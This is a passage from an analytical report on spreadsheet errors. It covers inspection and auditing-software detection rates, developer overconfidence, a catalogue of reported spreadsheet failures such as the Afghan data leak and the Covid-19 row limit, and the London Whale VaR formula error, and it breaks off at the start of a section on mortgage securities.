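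Slow inspections may find more errors partly because code with many errors takes longer to inspect, since the team has to stop and discuss each one. The same problem affects a comparison by Weller, in which teams of four found errors in 2.8% of lines and teams of three in 1.8%, because companies may assign bigger teams to riskier code. The exact limits are therefore less certain than the general point that hurried inspectors miss errors.

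At 100 formulas an hour, three people would need a total of six hours to read the 200-formula spreadsheet, plus time for meetings. Commercial jobs are much bigger, averaging about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in total, according to Aurigemma and Panko. Software companies spend roughly a third of their development effort on testing and inspection, and several rounds reduce the share of lines with errors from 2–5% to about 0.1–0.3%. Even with an error rate of 0.2% per formula, a 200-formula spreadsheet would have a 33% chance of containing an error.

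Panko wants companies to spend a similar share of their time checking important spreadsheets. When he asked developers whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing, they typically replied that this would be crazy. They are probably right about a small departmental budget, since the inspection could easily cost more than the errors. Their answer is much harder to defend for the tax workbooks at the financial firm in the Dartmouth audits.

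Some checks take less work, but each has a serious weakness. Panko recommends first looking over the results to see whether they are reasonable, which takes little time, but he found no evidence that this greatly reduces errors or reliably catches the worst ones. Programmers often run a program on test inputs and compare the output with the right answer, but with a complex spreadsheet there may be no independent way to know the right answer without building a second spreadsheet.

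### Auditing programs

Software that flags suspicious cells would be the cheapest way to inspect a spreadsheet, and it can find many errors that were planted for a test. In *Spreadsheet Auditing Software*, Nixon and O'Hara (2010) tried Excel's built-in functions and four specialist programs on a spreadsheet with 17 errors. Aurigemma and Panko give the specialist programs scores of 27% to 84%. But Nixon had planted the errors himself, and for most of the programs he also judged whether the output would have led a user to them. Two of the errors were missing rows, and Nixon and O'Hara report that Excel's functions, the Spreadsheet Detective and the Excel Auditor revealed neither.

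Aurigemma and Panko studied 97 errors that students had made by accident in 44 spreadsheets while trying to build a two-year income statement. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it had any errors, and together they found 54 of the 97 (56%). Five more students ran Excel's error checker and a program called Spreadsheet Professional. These students knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether the software had usefully flagged them. They recorded five useful flags out of 970 opportunities (97 errors, five students and two programs), or 0.52%.

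Aurigemma and Panko describe this as catching one error in 200, which slightly understates how well the software did. The five students were judging the same programs on the same files, and all five flags came from one student. If each error is counted once, the programs may have usefully flagged up to five of the 97, or about 5%, which is still far below 56%.

The programs did so badly mainly because most of the errors, 84% by the researchers' classification, were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong idea before typing anything. A formula that correctly carries out a wrong idea contains nothing unusual for a program to flag. People also had difficulty with planning errors but still caught 48% of them, compared with 69% of execution errors.

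The experiment did not include the colour-coded maps that the Dartmouth auditors had found so useful. Those auditors found only about 18% of their errors by reading formulas after running the software, which suggests that software can find most errors. Aurigemma and Panko suspect instead that the auditors missed many planning errors, because they worked quickly and could not ask the developers what the spreadsheets were for. The second reason is more convincing, because at 100 formulas an hour the average audit was long enough to read a spreadsheet of median size, although the auditors also had to run the software and write up the errors in that time.

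### Does experience help?

A 1993 experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues is the usual evidence that spreadsheet experience does not make people better at finding errors. They gave 30 accountants and 30 MBA students spreadsheets with planted errors, and participants found 56% of the errors on average. Those with more spreadsheet experience finished faster but were no more accurate. The accountants did slightly better than the students, so knowing the subject may have helped more than knowing the software.

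Bishop and McDaid, by contrast, found that professionals did better than students. The 13 professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, while the 34 students corrected 58% in 36 minutes. For errors in formulas, the figures were 79% and 63%. Bishop and McDaid point out that Galletta's team relied on people's own ratings of their expertise, which might have hidden a real difference. Their own comparison also has weaknesses, because the professionals had agreed to take part individually and worked on an emailed file with no time limit, while the students did the exercise in a class period. Experience probably helps, but these professionals still left about a fifth of the formula errors uncorrected in a small, tidy spreadsheet.

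The professionals also did worse than the students on one simple error. According to a note on the sheet, a formula was supposed to warn when spending exceeded 70,000, but it used 7,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice, and none of them corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they did not read the number closely.

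People's expectations also affect which errors they find. Professionals corrected only 17% of spelling mistakes and other clerical errors, and most of the professionals thought these errors were irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin with nearly the same spreadsheet, students who had been warned about such errors found 66% of them.

Bishop and McDaid's software recorded every cell that people selected. Those who looked at more cells corrected more errors, and differences in coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in scores. This suggests that inspectors might do better if they were shown which cells they had not yet looked at. The same researchers tested a tool that does this in *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), with eight students using it and eight working without it. Students with the tool corrected 62% of the errors and those without it 59%,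 a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Looking at more cells may be a habit of careful inspectors rather than the reason they correct more errors.

### Overconfidence

Most developers seem to believe their spreadsheets are already correct, so few would volunteer for hours of tedious inspection. In Panko (2008), *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, 35 students working alone built an income statement and then estimated the probability that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18% and the median was 10%, but 86% had made an error. When Panko showed one class these results and asked who thought their own spreadsheet was correct, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

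Another 45 students did the same task in groups of three. Only 27% of the groups made an error, and on average the groups estimated a 13% chance that they had made one. Their confidence was more realistic mainly because their work was better. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 15 groups, but the result suggests that a second and third person can help build a spreadsheet correctly as well as check it afterwards.

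Experienced people can be overconfident too. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets and on average described themselves as "quite confident", but 63% of the spreadsheets had errors. Panko attributes this overconfidence to a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players judge their chances well because they see the result of every hand and analyse it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands but don't have to learn from them, and they are no better calibrated than the public. A faulty program often crashes, but a faulty spreadsheet usually displays a plausible number. Developers who skip inspection finish sooner and seldom discover the errors they missed.

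Finding a few errors can make people more overconfident, because they see the errors they catch as evidence of skill and don't know how many they missed. Panko tried to correct this by telling some students, before they started, what percentage of earlier students had got the same task wrong. The warning made them less overconfident and slightly more accurate. Regularly telling inspectors what they had missed would give them much better feedback, but someone else would have to check their work.

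### Seeded errors and real work

The strongest objection to many of these experiments is that researchers choose the errors. They tend to pick ones that are easy to define, and may not think of the misunderstandings that cause trouble in practice. Whether errors are seeded or natural makes an enormous difference for auditing software, as the gap between Nixon and O'Hara's results and the 0.52% figure shows. It seems to matter much less for human inspectors, since students found 56% of natural errors, close to the usual rate for seeded ones. But that comparison rests mainly on one study, whose natural errors came from students solving a textbook problem.

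Inspectors in laboratory experiments also know they are being tested, and they have many errors to find. Bishop and McDaid put 42 errors into three small worksheets. An office reviewer may read hundreds of correct formulas for each wrong one, which makes it harder to stay alert. But office staff may know the business well, have more time, and be able to ask the developer what a formula is for. It is unclear which effect is larger for someone who inspects every formula. Most office reviews are far less thorough, so 60% is probably too high an estimate for them.

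Researchers could estimate detection rates in real spreadsheets by having two people inspect each one separately. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if they find 12 and 10 errors with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14 different errors, so about one is left. Panko noted in 2016 that none of the inspections of operational spreadsheets had used this method.

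The method would probably give too low a total, because it assumes that the two inspectors' misses are independent. Suppose a workbook contains 100 errors, half easy to find and half hard, with the same detection rates as before, 95% and 31%. Two inspectors would each find about 63, with about 50 in common. The formula would give a total of 79 or 80. Together they would have found 76 different errors and would conclude that three or four were left, when 24 were.

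## Collected reports of spreadsheet failures and their consequences

Some of the errors that checkers miss are reported in the news. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), a society of researchers and practitioners, has spent two decades collecting these reports, which it calls horror stories. Thorne and Collins compiled their collection of 121 incidents from this archive.

### Gathering and sorting the cases

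Thorne and Collins started with the 101 cases that EuSpRIG had listed by early 2024 and added 28 from a later search. They then removed entries that did not belong, such as a duplicate, a regulator's advisory and a Babylonian clay tablet with arithmetic mistakes. They used ChatGPT to generate some broad groupings, then went through the cases by hand, moved those it had misplaced, and refined the groups into twelve categories, with each case in only one.

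| Category | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic | Wrong formula, range or assumption | 35 |
| Data entry | Someone typed or copied a wrong value | 19 |
| Data handling | Pasting, sorting or transferring data introduced an error | 17 |
| Hidden or embedded data | A shared file contained material that its sender could not see | 12 |
| Governance | Nobody controlled versions or changes, or too much depended on one file | 10 |
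| Capacity and format | The software cut off or converted data | 6 |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone used the spreadsheet for fraud | 6 |
| Design | A confusing layout misled users | 5 |
| Unclassified | Reports gave no cause | 5 |
| Disclosure | Someone sent or published the wrong file | 3 |
| Broken links | A link between sheets or files failed | 2 |
| Security | An attacker used a spreadsheet to break in | 1 |

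Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. Thorne and Collins say they set aside ten of the 129 cases, which would leave 119, but the exclusions they list add up to only seven. They mention three unclassified cases in the text and five in their table. The appendix has 124 rows, or 121 without the three marked with an asterisk.

These discrepancies are too small to change the overall pattern, but what counts as a case matters more. Corrupted gene names appear three times, as a 2016 study, a 2020 response and a later follow-up, and make up half of the capacity and format category. One entry listed as a formula error is a broadcast about spreadsheet disasters. Some cases could fit several categories. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres too short because the spreadsheet of barrier positions needed a correction that only former staff had known about. Thorne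 and Collins count this as a data-entry error, but it could equally be classed as a failure of governance.

### What the counts can show

Ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling account for 71 of the 121 cases, and they occur in every period. They made up two-thirds of cases from 2010 to 2019 and just under half from 2020 to 2026. Cases involving hidden data rose from 4 of the 79 before 2020 to 8 of the 42 since.

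The extra search does not explain this rise, because the 42 recent cases are split evenly between the original archive and the later search, and each half includes four cases of hidden data. Reporting may explain some of it. British organisations must notify the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, of serious data breaches, while most firms can correct a wrong formula without telling anyone. A leak also makes a better news story. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a routine information request with a spreadsheet that listed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and staff. A formula error that leads a firm to choose a slightly worse supplier is unlikely to make the news, even if the firm discovers it.

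The archive also cannot provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use or how many failures went unpublicized. It has 36 cases from 2010–14 and 27 from 2015–19, a decline that may have occurred because spreadsheets became safer or because journalists lost interest.

### The size of an error and the decision it affects

The contrast between Magellan and TransAlta supports Thorne and Collins's main claim, that criticality explains harm better than the size of the error does. Another of their comparisons is less convincing, because one error was roughly 20 times as large as the other and the smaller one turned out in the organisation's favour. In 2018 a £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks group that was already fragile. A similar kind of error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, ended with the discovery of about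 $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

How critical a spreadsheet is also does not fully explain how much harm an error in it causes. In 2026, a shifted row in the file used to distribute state education money gave Sutter County, California, about $105 million instead of $25 million. The county noticed and returned the excess, so there was little lasting harm. In Gallatin County, Montana, a smaller error made taxpayers overpay by $8.5 million and later forced cuts to a fire department's budget. The difference seems to be how soon someone noticed and how easily the money could be returned.

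The size of an error can still matter a great deal for any one decision. Someone at the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com entered an account number in the field for a refund amount, where an ordinary typing error might have cost a few dollars. The company sent a customer A$10.5 million and did not notice for seven months.

The claim also risks becoming circular if people judge how critical a spreadsheet was by how much harm it did. A fair test would rate how critical an organisation's spreadsheets are in advance and then record every error, including harmless ones, which are mostly missing from the archive. Still, people can often tell beforehand that a file is important. The design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh, for example, clearly deserved a careful check, but an error in it went unnoticed for eight years, until inspectors judged the completed building unsafe to open.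 Correcting the ventilation cost £16 million.

### The Afghan applicants

The most serious leak in the collection came from sharing a spreadsheet, not from a wrong calculation. On 22 February 2022 a British defence official emailed a trusted contact outside the Ministry of Defence a spreadsheet of Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. Many of them had worked with British forces. Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* reported that the official thought the spreadsheet covered about 150 applicants. It actually had 33,345 lines of data on about 18,700 applicants, according to *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The data included names, contact details and some information about relatives.

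The ministry found out 18 months later, when details of ten people appeared on Facebook. A High Court order then barred anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself until July 2025. Meanwhile, the government secretly set up a resettlement scheme for those it considered most at risk. The ministry estimates that 7,355 people qualified as a direct result of the leak and that resettling them will cost about £850 million, or roughly £116,000 each. That figure leaves out legal costs and compensation, and auditors said they had not seen enough evidence to be confident in it, according to the BBC's *Government unable to calculate Afghan data breach cost, watchdog says*. The figure of over £2 billion in the National Audit Office's *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach* covers all the ministry's Afghan resettlement from 2021 to 2029, most of which is not due to the leak.

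The danger added by the leak is much less clear. An independent review by Paul Rimmer in 2025 concluded that being on the list was unlikely in itself to make someone a target for the Taliban. Rimmer described the scheme as an extremely significant response to a "potentially limited net additional risk". Most of the measurable cost therefore came from a precaution. The precaution may still have been reasonable in 2023, when the court accepted that publicity would probably lead the Taliban to the data.

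Thorne and Collins say the ministry could have avoided the leak by exporting the data to a simpler format, such as a CSV text file or a PDF. A PDF would normally leave out hidden rows and tabs, but whether a CSV file would have prevented the leak depends on how the data was hidden. The BBC refers to a hidden tab, which Excel leaves out when it saves a different sheet as a CSV file. Thorne and Collins and Arab News refer to hidden rows, which Excel includes, so the official would have had to open the new file and notice that it was far too long.

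The ministry had reason to expect a data breach. The regulator fined it £350,000 for emails in September 2021 that showed Afghan applicants one another's addresses, and the unit handling applications had 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025. The parliamentary Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) called the leak a foreseeable systemic failure, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*.

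### Gene names and government debt

Excel automatically converts some gene names into dates, such as SEPT1 into 1 September. In 2016 Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta examined 35,175 supplementary Excel files from published papers and found such errors in about a fifth of the papers with gene lists. This is one of the few cases in the archive with a known failure rate, because they searched the correct files as well as the corrupted ones. It is also a common-mode failure, since one default setting caused the same error in hundreds of papers.

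In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed some of them. SEPT1, for example, became SEPTIN1. A 2021 follow-up found errors in about 31% of papers with gene lists, but it covered many more journals than the earlier study, so the problem had not necessarily become worse. The practical harm is hard to estimate. Someone searching a corrupted list for SEPT1 will not find it, but the paper's main analysis may have used a different, correct file.

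Reinhart and Rogoff's debt study reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by 0.1% a year on average. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reworked the data in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2014) and found average growth of 2.2%. The spreadsheet error, a formula that left out five countries, caused only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage point difference, although it received much of the attention.

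Most of the rest came from two other choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early post-war years for a few countries. They had also weighted every country equally, however long its debt had been above 90%, so a single bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in the UK. These choices reinforced each other, so any exact split between their effects is somewhat arbitrary. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their method. Correcting only the formula would have raised the average from −0.1% to about 0.2%, which still suggested that highly indebted economies barely grow.

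### The missing Covid-19 cases

In autumn 2020, English laboratories reported positive Covid-19 tests to Public Health England, which passed the cases on to the national contact-tracing service. Tracers asked infected people whom they had recently been close to, then told those contacts to isolate. Public Health England processed the data in an old Excel format, XLS, which allows at most 65,536 rows per sheet. Once a file reached that limit, any further cases were missing from the data sent to the tracers.

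This affected 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October, or 15–20% of all new cases. The infected people still received their results, but tracers reached an estimated 48,000 contacts late. Public Health England discovered the problem on the night of 2 October. Comparing the number of cases received with the number passed on would have revealed it on the first day.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used the error as a natural experiment because it seemed to have affected some districts more than others by chance. They had no official data on where the people in the missing cases lived, so they compared old and new versions of the government's public statistics. For tests taken from 20 to 27 September, they subtracted each district's cases known on 2 October from those known in mid-November. This gave them 7,242 late cases, less than half the official total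 but the ones they could identify most reliably.

They then compared 315 districts before and after the error. In simplified form, their model was:

New cases per person = district effect + date effect + β × late cases per person + controls

The term with β applies only after the error began. The district effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the date effect accounts for changes across the whole country. The controls let places that had different levels of infection or testing before the error follow different trends. β measures how many extra new cases a day were associated with each late case.

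The study's main estimate of β was about 0.6. Over the six weeks studied, this comes to about 25 extra infections for each late case, or 184,324 in total. The same method gave 2,433 extra deaths. The study's summary of results from different versions of the analysis gives ranges of 126,836 to 185,188 infections and 1,521 to 2,049 deaths, so the main estimate of deaths is above the range.

With 90% confidence, Fetzer and Graeber attributed between 13% and 40% of nearly 600,000 detected infections to the error, or roughly 78,000 to 240,000. Their estimate of deaths was less certain, and they warned against taking any of these figures at face value. The journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), instead reported that timely tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths.

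The main concern is that districts with more late cases might have had faster-growing outbreaks anyway. Fetzer and Graeber tried to rule this out by matching districts with similar outbreaks, such as Adur and Watford, which had 6.3 and 3.4 late cases per 100,000 people. The results barely changed when they accounted for 55 other characteristics of each area, including the share of students. Delays in reporting tests from other dates did not predict later growth in the same way. Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, an appraisal of the study, praised the design but noted that unmeasured regional causes of growth could still have affected the results.

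The timing suggests that the estimates include some growth that was under way before the error. The estimated effect on infections was already large among tests taken from 21 to 27 September, although the first missing reports were not due until the 25th. Some of these early infections were the late cases themselves, but the delay could hardly have caused many others so soon. Deaths were also already higher in the week of 5 October, when few people infected because of the delay would have had time to die.

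### Following the people affected

A second study, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), used individual records instead of district totals and found much less harm. It compared 15,285 people whose cases had been delayed with 43,742 others from around the same time. Tracing took about three days longer for the delayed group. The researchers then followed these people's contacts, and the contacts of those who became infected.

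The delay should have mattered most for this second set of contacts, since an infected person who has not heard from a tracer may keep meeting people. Among contacts outside the home, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. But most contacts lived in the same household as the infected person, where isolation is less effective, and overall infection rates were almost identical at 5.8% and 5.7%. Hospital admissions did not differ significantly either.

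The results for deaths are nearly uninformative. In the second set of contacts, one of 6,045 people in the delayed group died within 60 days of a positive test, compared with seven of 21,201 in the comparison group. The estimated odds of death were 0.7 times as high with the delay, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.0, so the delay could have tripled the risk without the study detecting it.

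Its results on infections are harder to reconcile with the larger estimates. The higher infection rates outside the home amount to fewer than 100 extra infections among the contacts in both sets. If each infection led to 1.4 more every six days, 100 extra infections would have grown to about 3,400 in total after six weeks, far below 127,000. This calculation overstates the total in one way, by ignoring the lower infection rates within delayed households. But it also leaves out anyone an infected person did not name, such as strangers on a bus, and superspreading events could have added many more.

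Findlater and colleagues may also have missed harm that affected both groups. Before the error, tracers needed no more than 24 hours to reach over 80% of the contacts they eventually found. According to Fetzer and Graeber, this share fell to just above 60% and took about three weeks to recover after the correction, perhaps because the sudden backlog overwhelmed the service. If the backlog also slowed tracing for the comparison group, the difference between the groups would understate the harm. Several members of Findlater's team worked for the agency that succeeded Public Health England, so they were not entirely independent of the organisation that had made the mistake.

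Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, rated the study of individuals as high quality and judged that its results did not suggest a benefit from contact tracing. They considered the overall evidence on contact tracing inconclusive, but the 13 studies they assessed did not include Fetzer and Graeber's.

The delay probably caused some extra infections, some of which may have been fatal. But the estimate of 1,500 or more deaths assumes that, without the delay, the worst-affected districts would have followed the same trend as the rest, and the early rise in cases and deaths makes that doubtful. The true number is probably well below 1,500, though neither study can establish how far below.

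## Inquiries into losses from financial models

In banking, the people who use a model often gain from a wrong answer, whereas nobody at Public Health England stood to gain from the missing Covid-19 cases. A risk estimate that is too low lets a trader hold larger positions, and a credit rating that is too high makes a security easier to sell. News reports rarely reveal such motives, but official investigators can read emails and listen to recorded calls, as they did after a trading loss at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and the collapse of highly rated mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008.

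### The London Whale's positions

JPMorgan, then the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by a small team in London. The press called the senior trader, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his trades were big enough to move the market. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee collected nearly 90,000 documents, and its report quotes at length from the bank's own task force report, published two months earlier.

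Iksil worked for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money was in safe bonds, but his team traded credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against a borrower failing to repay. In *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) give the example of an investor who pays $5 million a year to protect a $100 million bond. The buyer doesn't have to own the bond, so a swap can also be a bet. If the borrower starts to look safer, new protection gets cheaper, and anyone who bought at the old price is overpaying.

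Iksil bought protection on riskier companies and covered part of the cost by selling protection on safer ones. For example, a trader who buys protection on $100 million of risky debt at 5% a year and sells protection on $300 million of safe debt at 1% pays $5 million a year and receives $3 million. If the market price of protection then falls to 4% for the risky debt and 0.9% for the safe debt, the trader overpays by $1 million a year on the first contract and gains only $0.3 million a year on the second. Something similar happened to Iksil in early 2012, on a far larger scale.

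*JPMorgan Chase London Whale A* (Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick, 2019) explains that Iksil received instructions that were hard to reconcile. Senior managers wanted the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Cancelling the protection would have cost about $500 million, which Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, was unwilling to pay. She also wanted the team to be able to profit from bankruptcies, as it had when American Airlines failed in 2011. Iksil tried to meet all these demands by trading more on both sides. The portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt covered, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

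Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, when the reported loss was still well below $1 billion. But the bank needed the rest of the year to close the positions, and other investors who knew about them traded against it.

### Over the limit

JPMorgan limited its traders partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. The bank used 5%, so it expected a worse loss on 12 or 13 trading days a year. According to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank calculated VaR by averaging the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the average loss on the worst eighth of days is almost exactly the loss exceeded on one day in 20. VaR does not measure how bad the worst days could be, and it is useful only if the past year is a fair guide to the near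 future.

On 9 January 2012 the whole bank's VaR was $123 million, just below its limit of $125 million. The CIO's was $88 million, against a limit of $95 million. Iksil's team kept adding positions, and on 16 January both figures went over their limits. The bank's VaR stayed above its limit for four days, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, received notices of the breach.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) could have reduced its positions, but its chief risk officer told his boss that the most important remedy was a new value-at-risk (VaR) model, which he expected to be ready by the end of the month. On 23 January, risk staff asked Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer to raise the bank's VaR limit to $140 million until 31 January. They predicted that the new model would reduce the CIO's VaR by 44%. Both men replied "I approve". Dimon later told the Senate subcommittee that he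 relied on his risk managers and could normally make such a decision in seconds.

By 27 January the CIO's VaR had exceeded even its own temporary limit of $105 million. The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for the 27th. This cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million without any change in its positions.

Someone had recommended lowering the CIO's limit from $95 million to $70 million at the same time, but the bank did not change it. If the new model gave half the old figure for the same positions, the $95 million limit now allowed as much risk as a $190 million limit had before, and even a $70 million limit would have allowed as much as a $140 million one had. Keeping the old level of risk would have required a limit of about $48 million, though a somewhat higher one would have been reasonable if the old model had overstated the risk.

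### The review

Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who built the new model, had never designed a VaR model before and told the Subcommittee that he had felt rushed. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised Iksil's trading. During the review, Martin-Artajo emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the groups that developed and approved the bank's models.

The reviewers found operational and mathematical problems and asked for action plans to fix them, with completion dates, but nobody set any dates or completed the plans. The OCC later concluded that the plans covered essential work that the bank should have finished before using the model. Staff had agreed by email to go ahead with the model before the review was complete if the January tests looked all right.

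JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and investigated any differences. This time, according to the task force, the reviewers did not compare the two models' results. They also did little testing against past data, because the CIO did not have enough of it. When Senate staff asked about testing, the bank said the question "touched a nerve".

A comparison would have raised the obvious question of why the new method's figures were half the old model's, when Hagan had described the method as conservative and expected it to give higher figures. He told the Subcommittee that he had never fully understood the old model, and that a drop of half was very surprising. He had not known about the drop at the time.

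Hagan also had to operate the model. He said he never received enough money for a database that would feed in trading data automatically, so he spent hours entering data by hand. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's description of a series of Excel spreadsheets completed by copying and pasting from one to another. The reviewers had called this process "error prone" and asked the CIO to automate it, but never checked whether the CIO had done so.

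One formula calculated how much a rate had changed. Hagan intended to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. According to the task force, which New Statesman quotes, the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

Intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) / 2)

Actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The spreadsheet divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so it recorded changes half as large as it should have. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, it recorded a rise of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and lowered the value at risk (VaR).

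Field auditors find errors in most large spreadsheets, so a wrong formula was not unusual. This one was hard to notice because its results looked plausible, but someone who knew what Hagan intended it to calculate could have found the error by working through one line by hand.

### How much the error mattered

The formula error and the drop in VaR both involve a factor of two, but this may be a coincidence. The error alone would have roughly halved the VaR if it affected every position equally. However, the new model also used a different method and had other faults, including a component that nobody had tested.

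The positions came from a strategy that the traders had chosen and managers had approved, not from the formula. Iksil's portfolio already covered a net $51 billion of debt at the end of 2011, and it was losing money before the bank adopted the new model. It lost more than $75 million in the last nine days of January.

Iksil later wrote that the need to reduce VaR had kept him from selling as much protection as he wanted, and the new model removed that obstacle. The day after the model was approved, he told Martin-Artajo that he had moved the portfolio toward selling more protection. The portfolio soon stood to lose money if companies became less creditworthy, which was the risk it was supposed to offset for the bank.

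An accurate VaR might not have stopped the trading. Between January and April the CIO's trades broke its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times, and by mid-April they had exceeded one limit by over 1,000%. Managers mostly ignored these breaches or raised the limits, as they had done with VaR in January.

But repeated increases would have been much harder to defend than a single eight-day increase. By 6 April the CIO's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one, far above the limit for the entire bank. The Subcommittee concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled in size without the new model. That conclusion is too strong, because Dimon could have approved another increase, but the new model probably made the loss much larger.

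The size of the fall in VaR also mattered. Hagan said his model generally gave figures about 20% lower than the old model's. A fall of that size on 27 January would have left the CIO's VaR at about $106 million, still over its $95 million limit.

Even the old model would not have prepared managers for the worst days. The portfolio's reported loss for 10 April was about $400 million, twice the VaR the old model had given for the whole CIO four days earlier. Traders had also hidden losses by valuing their positions at unusually favourable prices. As a result, by 16 March the reported loss for the year was $161 million instead of $593 million, so managers were relying on misleading figures for both risk and losses.

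### Accepting the number people wanted

In December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent Drew a plan to reduce the CIO's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Of this, $7 billion would come from changing models, including $500 million from the VaR model. He was counting on a lower figure before anyone had approved the calculation. This is motivated acceptance, in which people check an output less carefully because it is the one they hoped for.

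The traders may still have sincerely believed that the old model was too cautious, and they had some evidence. Hagan pointed out that the bank had not lost more than its VaR on any day in the previous year. If each day has a 5% chance of a larger loss and the days are independent, the probability of 250 days without one is about 1 in 370,000. Bad days tend to cluster, so the true probability is higher, but the bank's VaR figures were probably too high that year. The CIO's figures were not necessarily too high, because they depended much more on a few very large positions.

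The reaction to another risk model suggests that the CIO's staff questioned bad results more than good ones. The comprehensive risk measure estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. In early March it put this loss at $6.3 billion for Iksil's portfolio, two to three times the January figures. The CIO's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage" and asked the head of the bank's modelling group to explain them. The VaR had halved a month earlier, and the Subcommittee found no sign that the reviewers had asked why.

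The $6.3 billion figure was close to the final loss partly by luck, since the measure was not a forecast and credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm. It was sensible to question a number that had more than doubled, but it was a mistake to question only the unwelcome number. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half overstating risk and half understating it, and staff catch 80% of the unwelcome overstatements but only 20% of the welcome understatements. Ten overstatements and 40 understatements remain, so the results understate risk four times as often as they overstate it, even though the model itself has no bias.

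### Two explanations for one loss

JPMorgan Chase attributed the loss mainly to poor judgement and weak supervision. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the judgement, execution and escalation of problems in its Chief Investment Office (CIO) as poor. The task force's final report added that the CIO had too few risk staff and that some lacked the necessary skills. According to CFO, a finance magazine, the report also noted that the unit's new chief risk officer was learning the job while the traders were building their worst positions. Fortune (2013) criticised the task force for blaming mostly junior employees and executives who had already left.

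JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that it had changed the VaR model to measure risk more accurately and prepare for new capital rules, not to let traders take more risk. The Subcommittee argued that the bank rushed to approve the model because the traders wanted to end the breach and take more risk. The emails from January support this, and the task force found some evidence that reviewers had worked faster under pressure and may have overlooked problems as a result. But the emails show only that people wanted a lower VaR, not that anyone knew about the wrong formula. Hagan said he had not noticed the faulty results until April or May.

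The two inquiries are not independent, because much of the Subcommittee's information about the spreadsheets came from the task force. Four central figures in London, including Iksil and Martin-Artajo, refused to speak to the Senate investigators. The OCC had reason to play down its own role, because it had asked no questions after the bank sent it notices about the new model in January.

JPMorgan Chase later paid regulators about $1.02 billion in penalties. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), the bank announced that it had halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, partly because of the loss. The bank also reported a record profit of $21.3 billion for the year, so it could easily absorb the damage. The mortgage-rating models that failed in 2007 did far more harm because investors around the world had relied on them.

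### How mortgages became AAA securities

Before the crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors residential mortgage-backed securities, which were shares of the repayments. They divided each pool into slices called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first and reached the top one only after the others were worthless. Banks then pooled tranches from many of these securities and sliced them again, creating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

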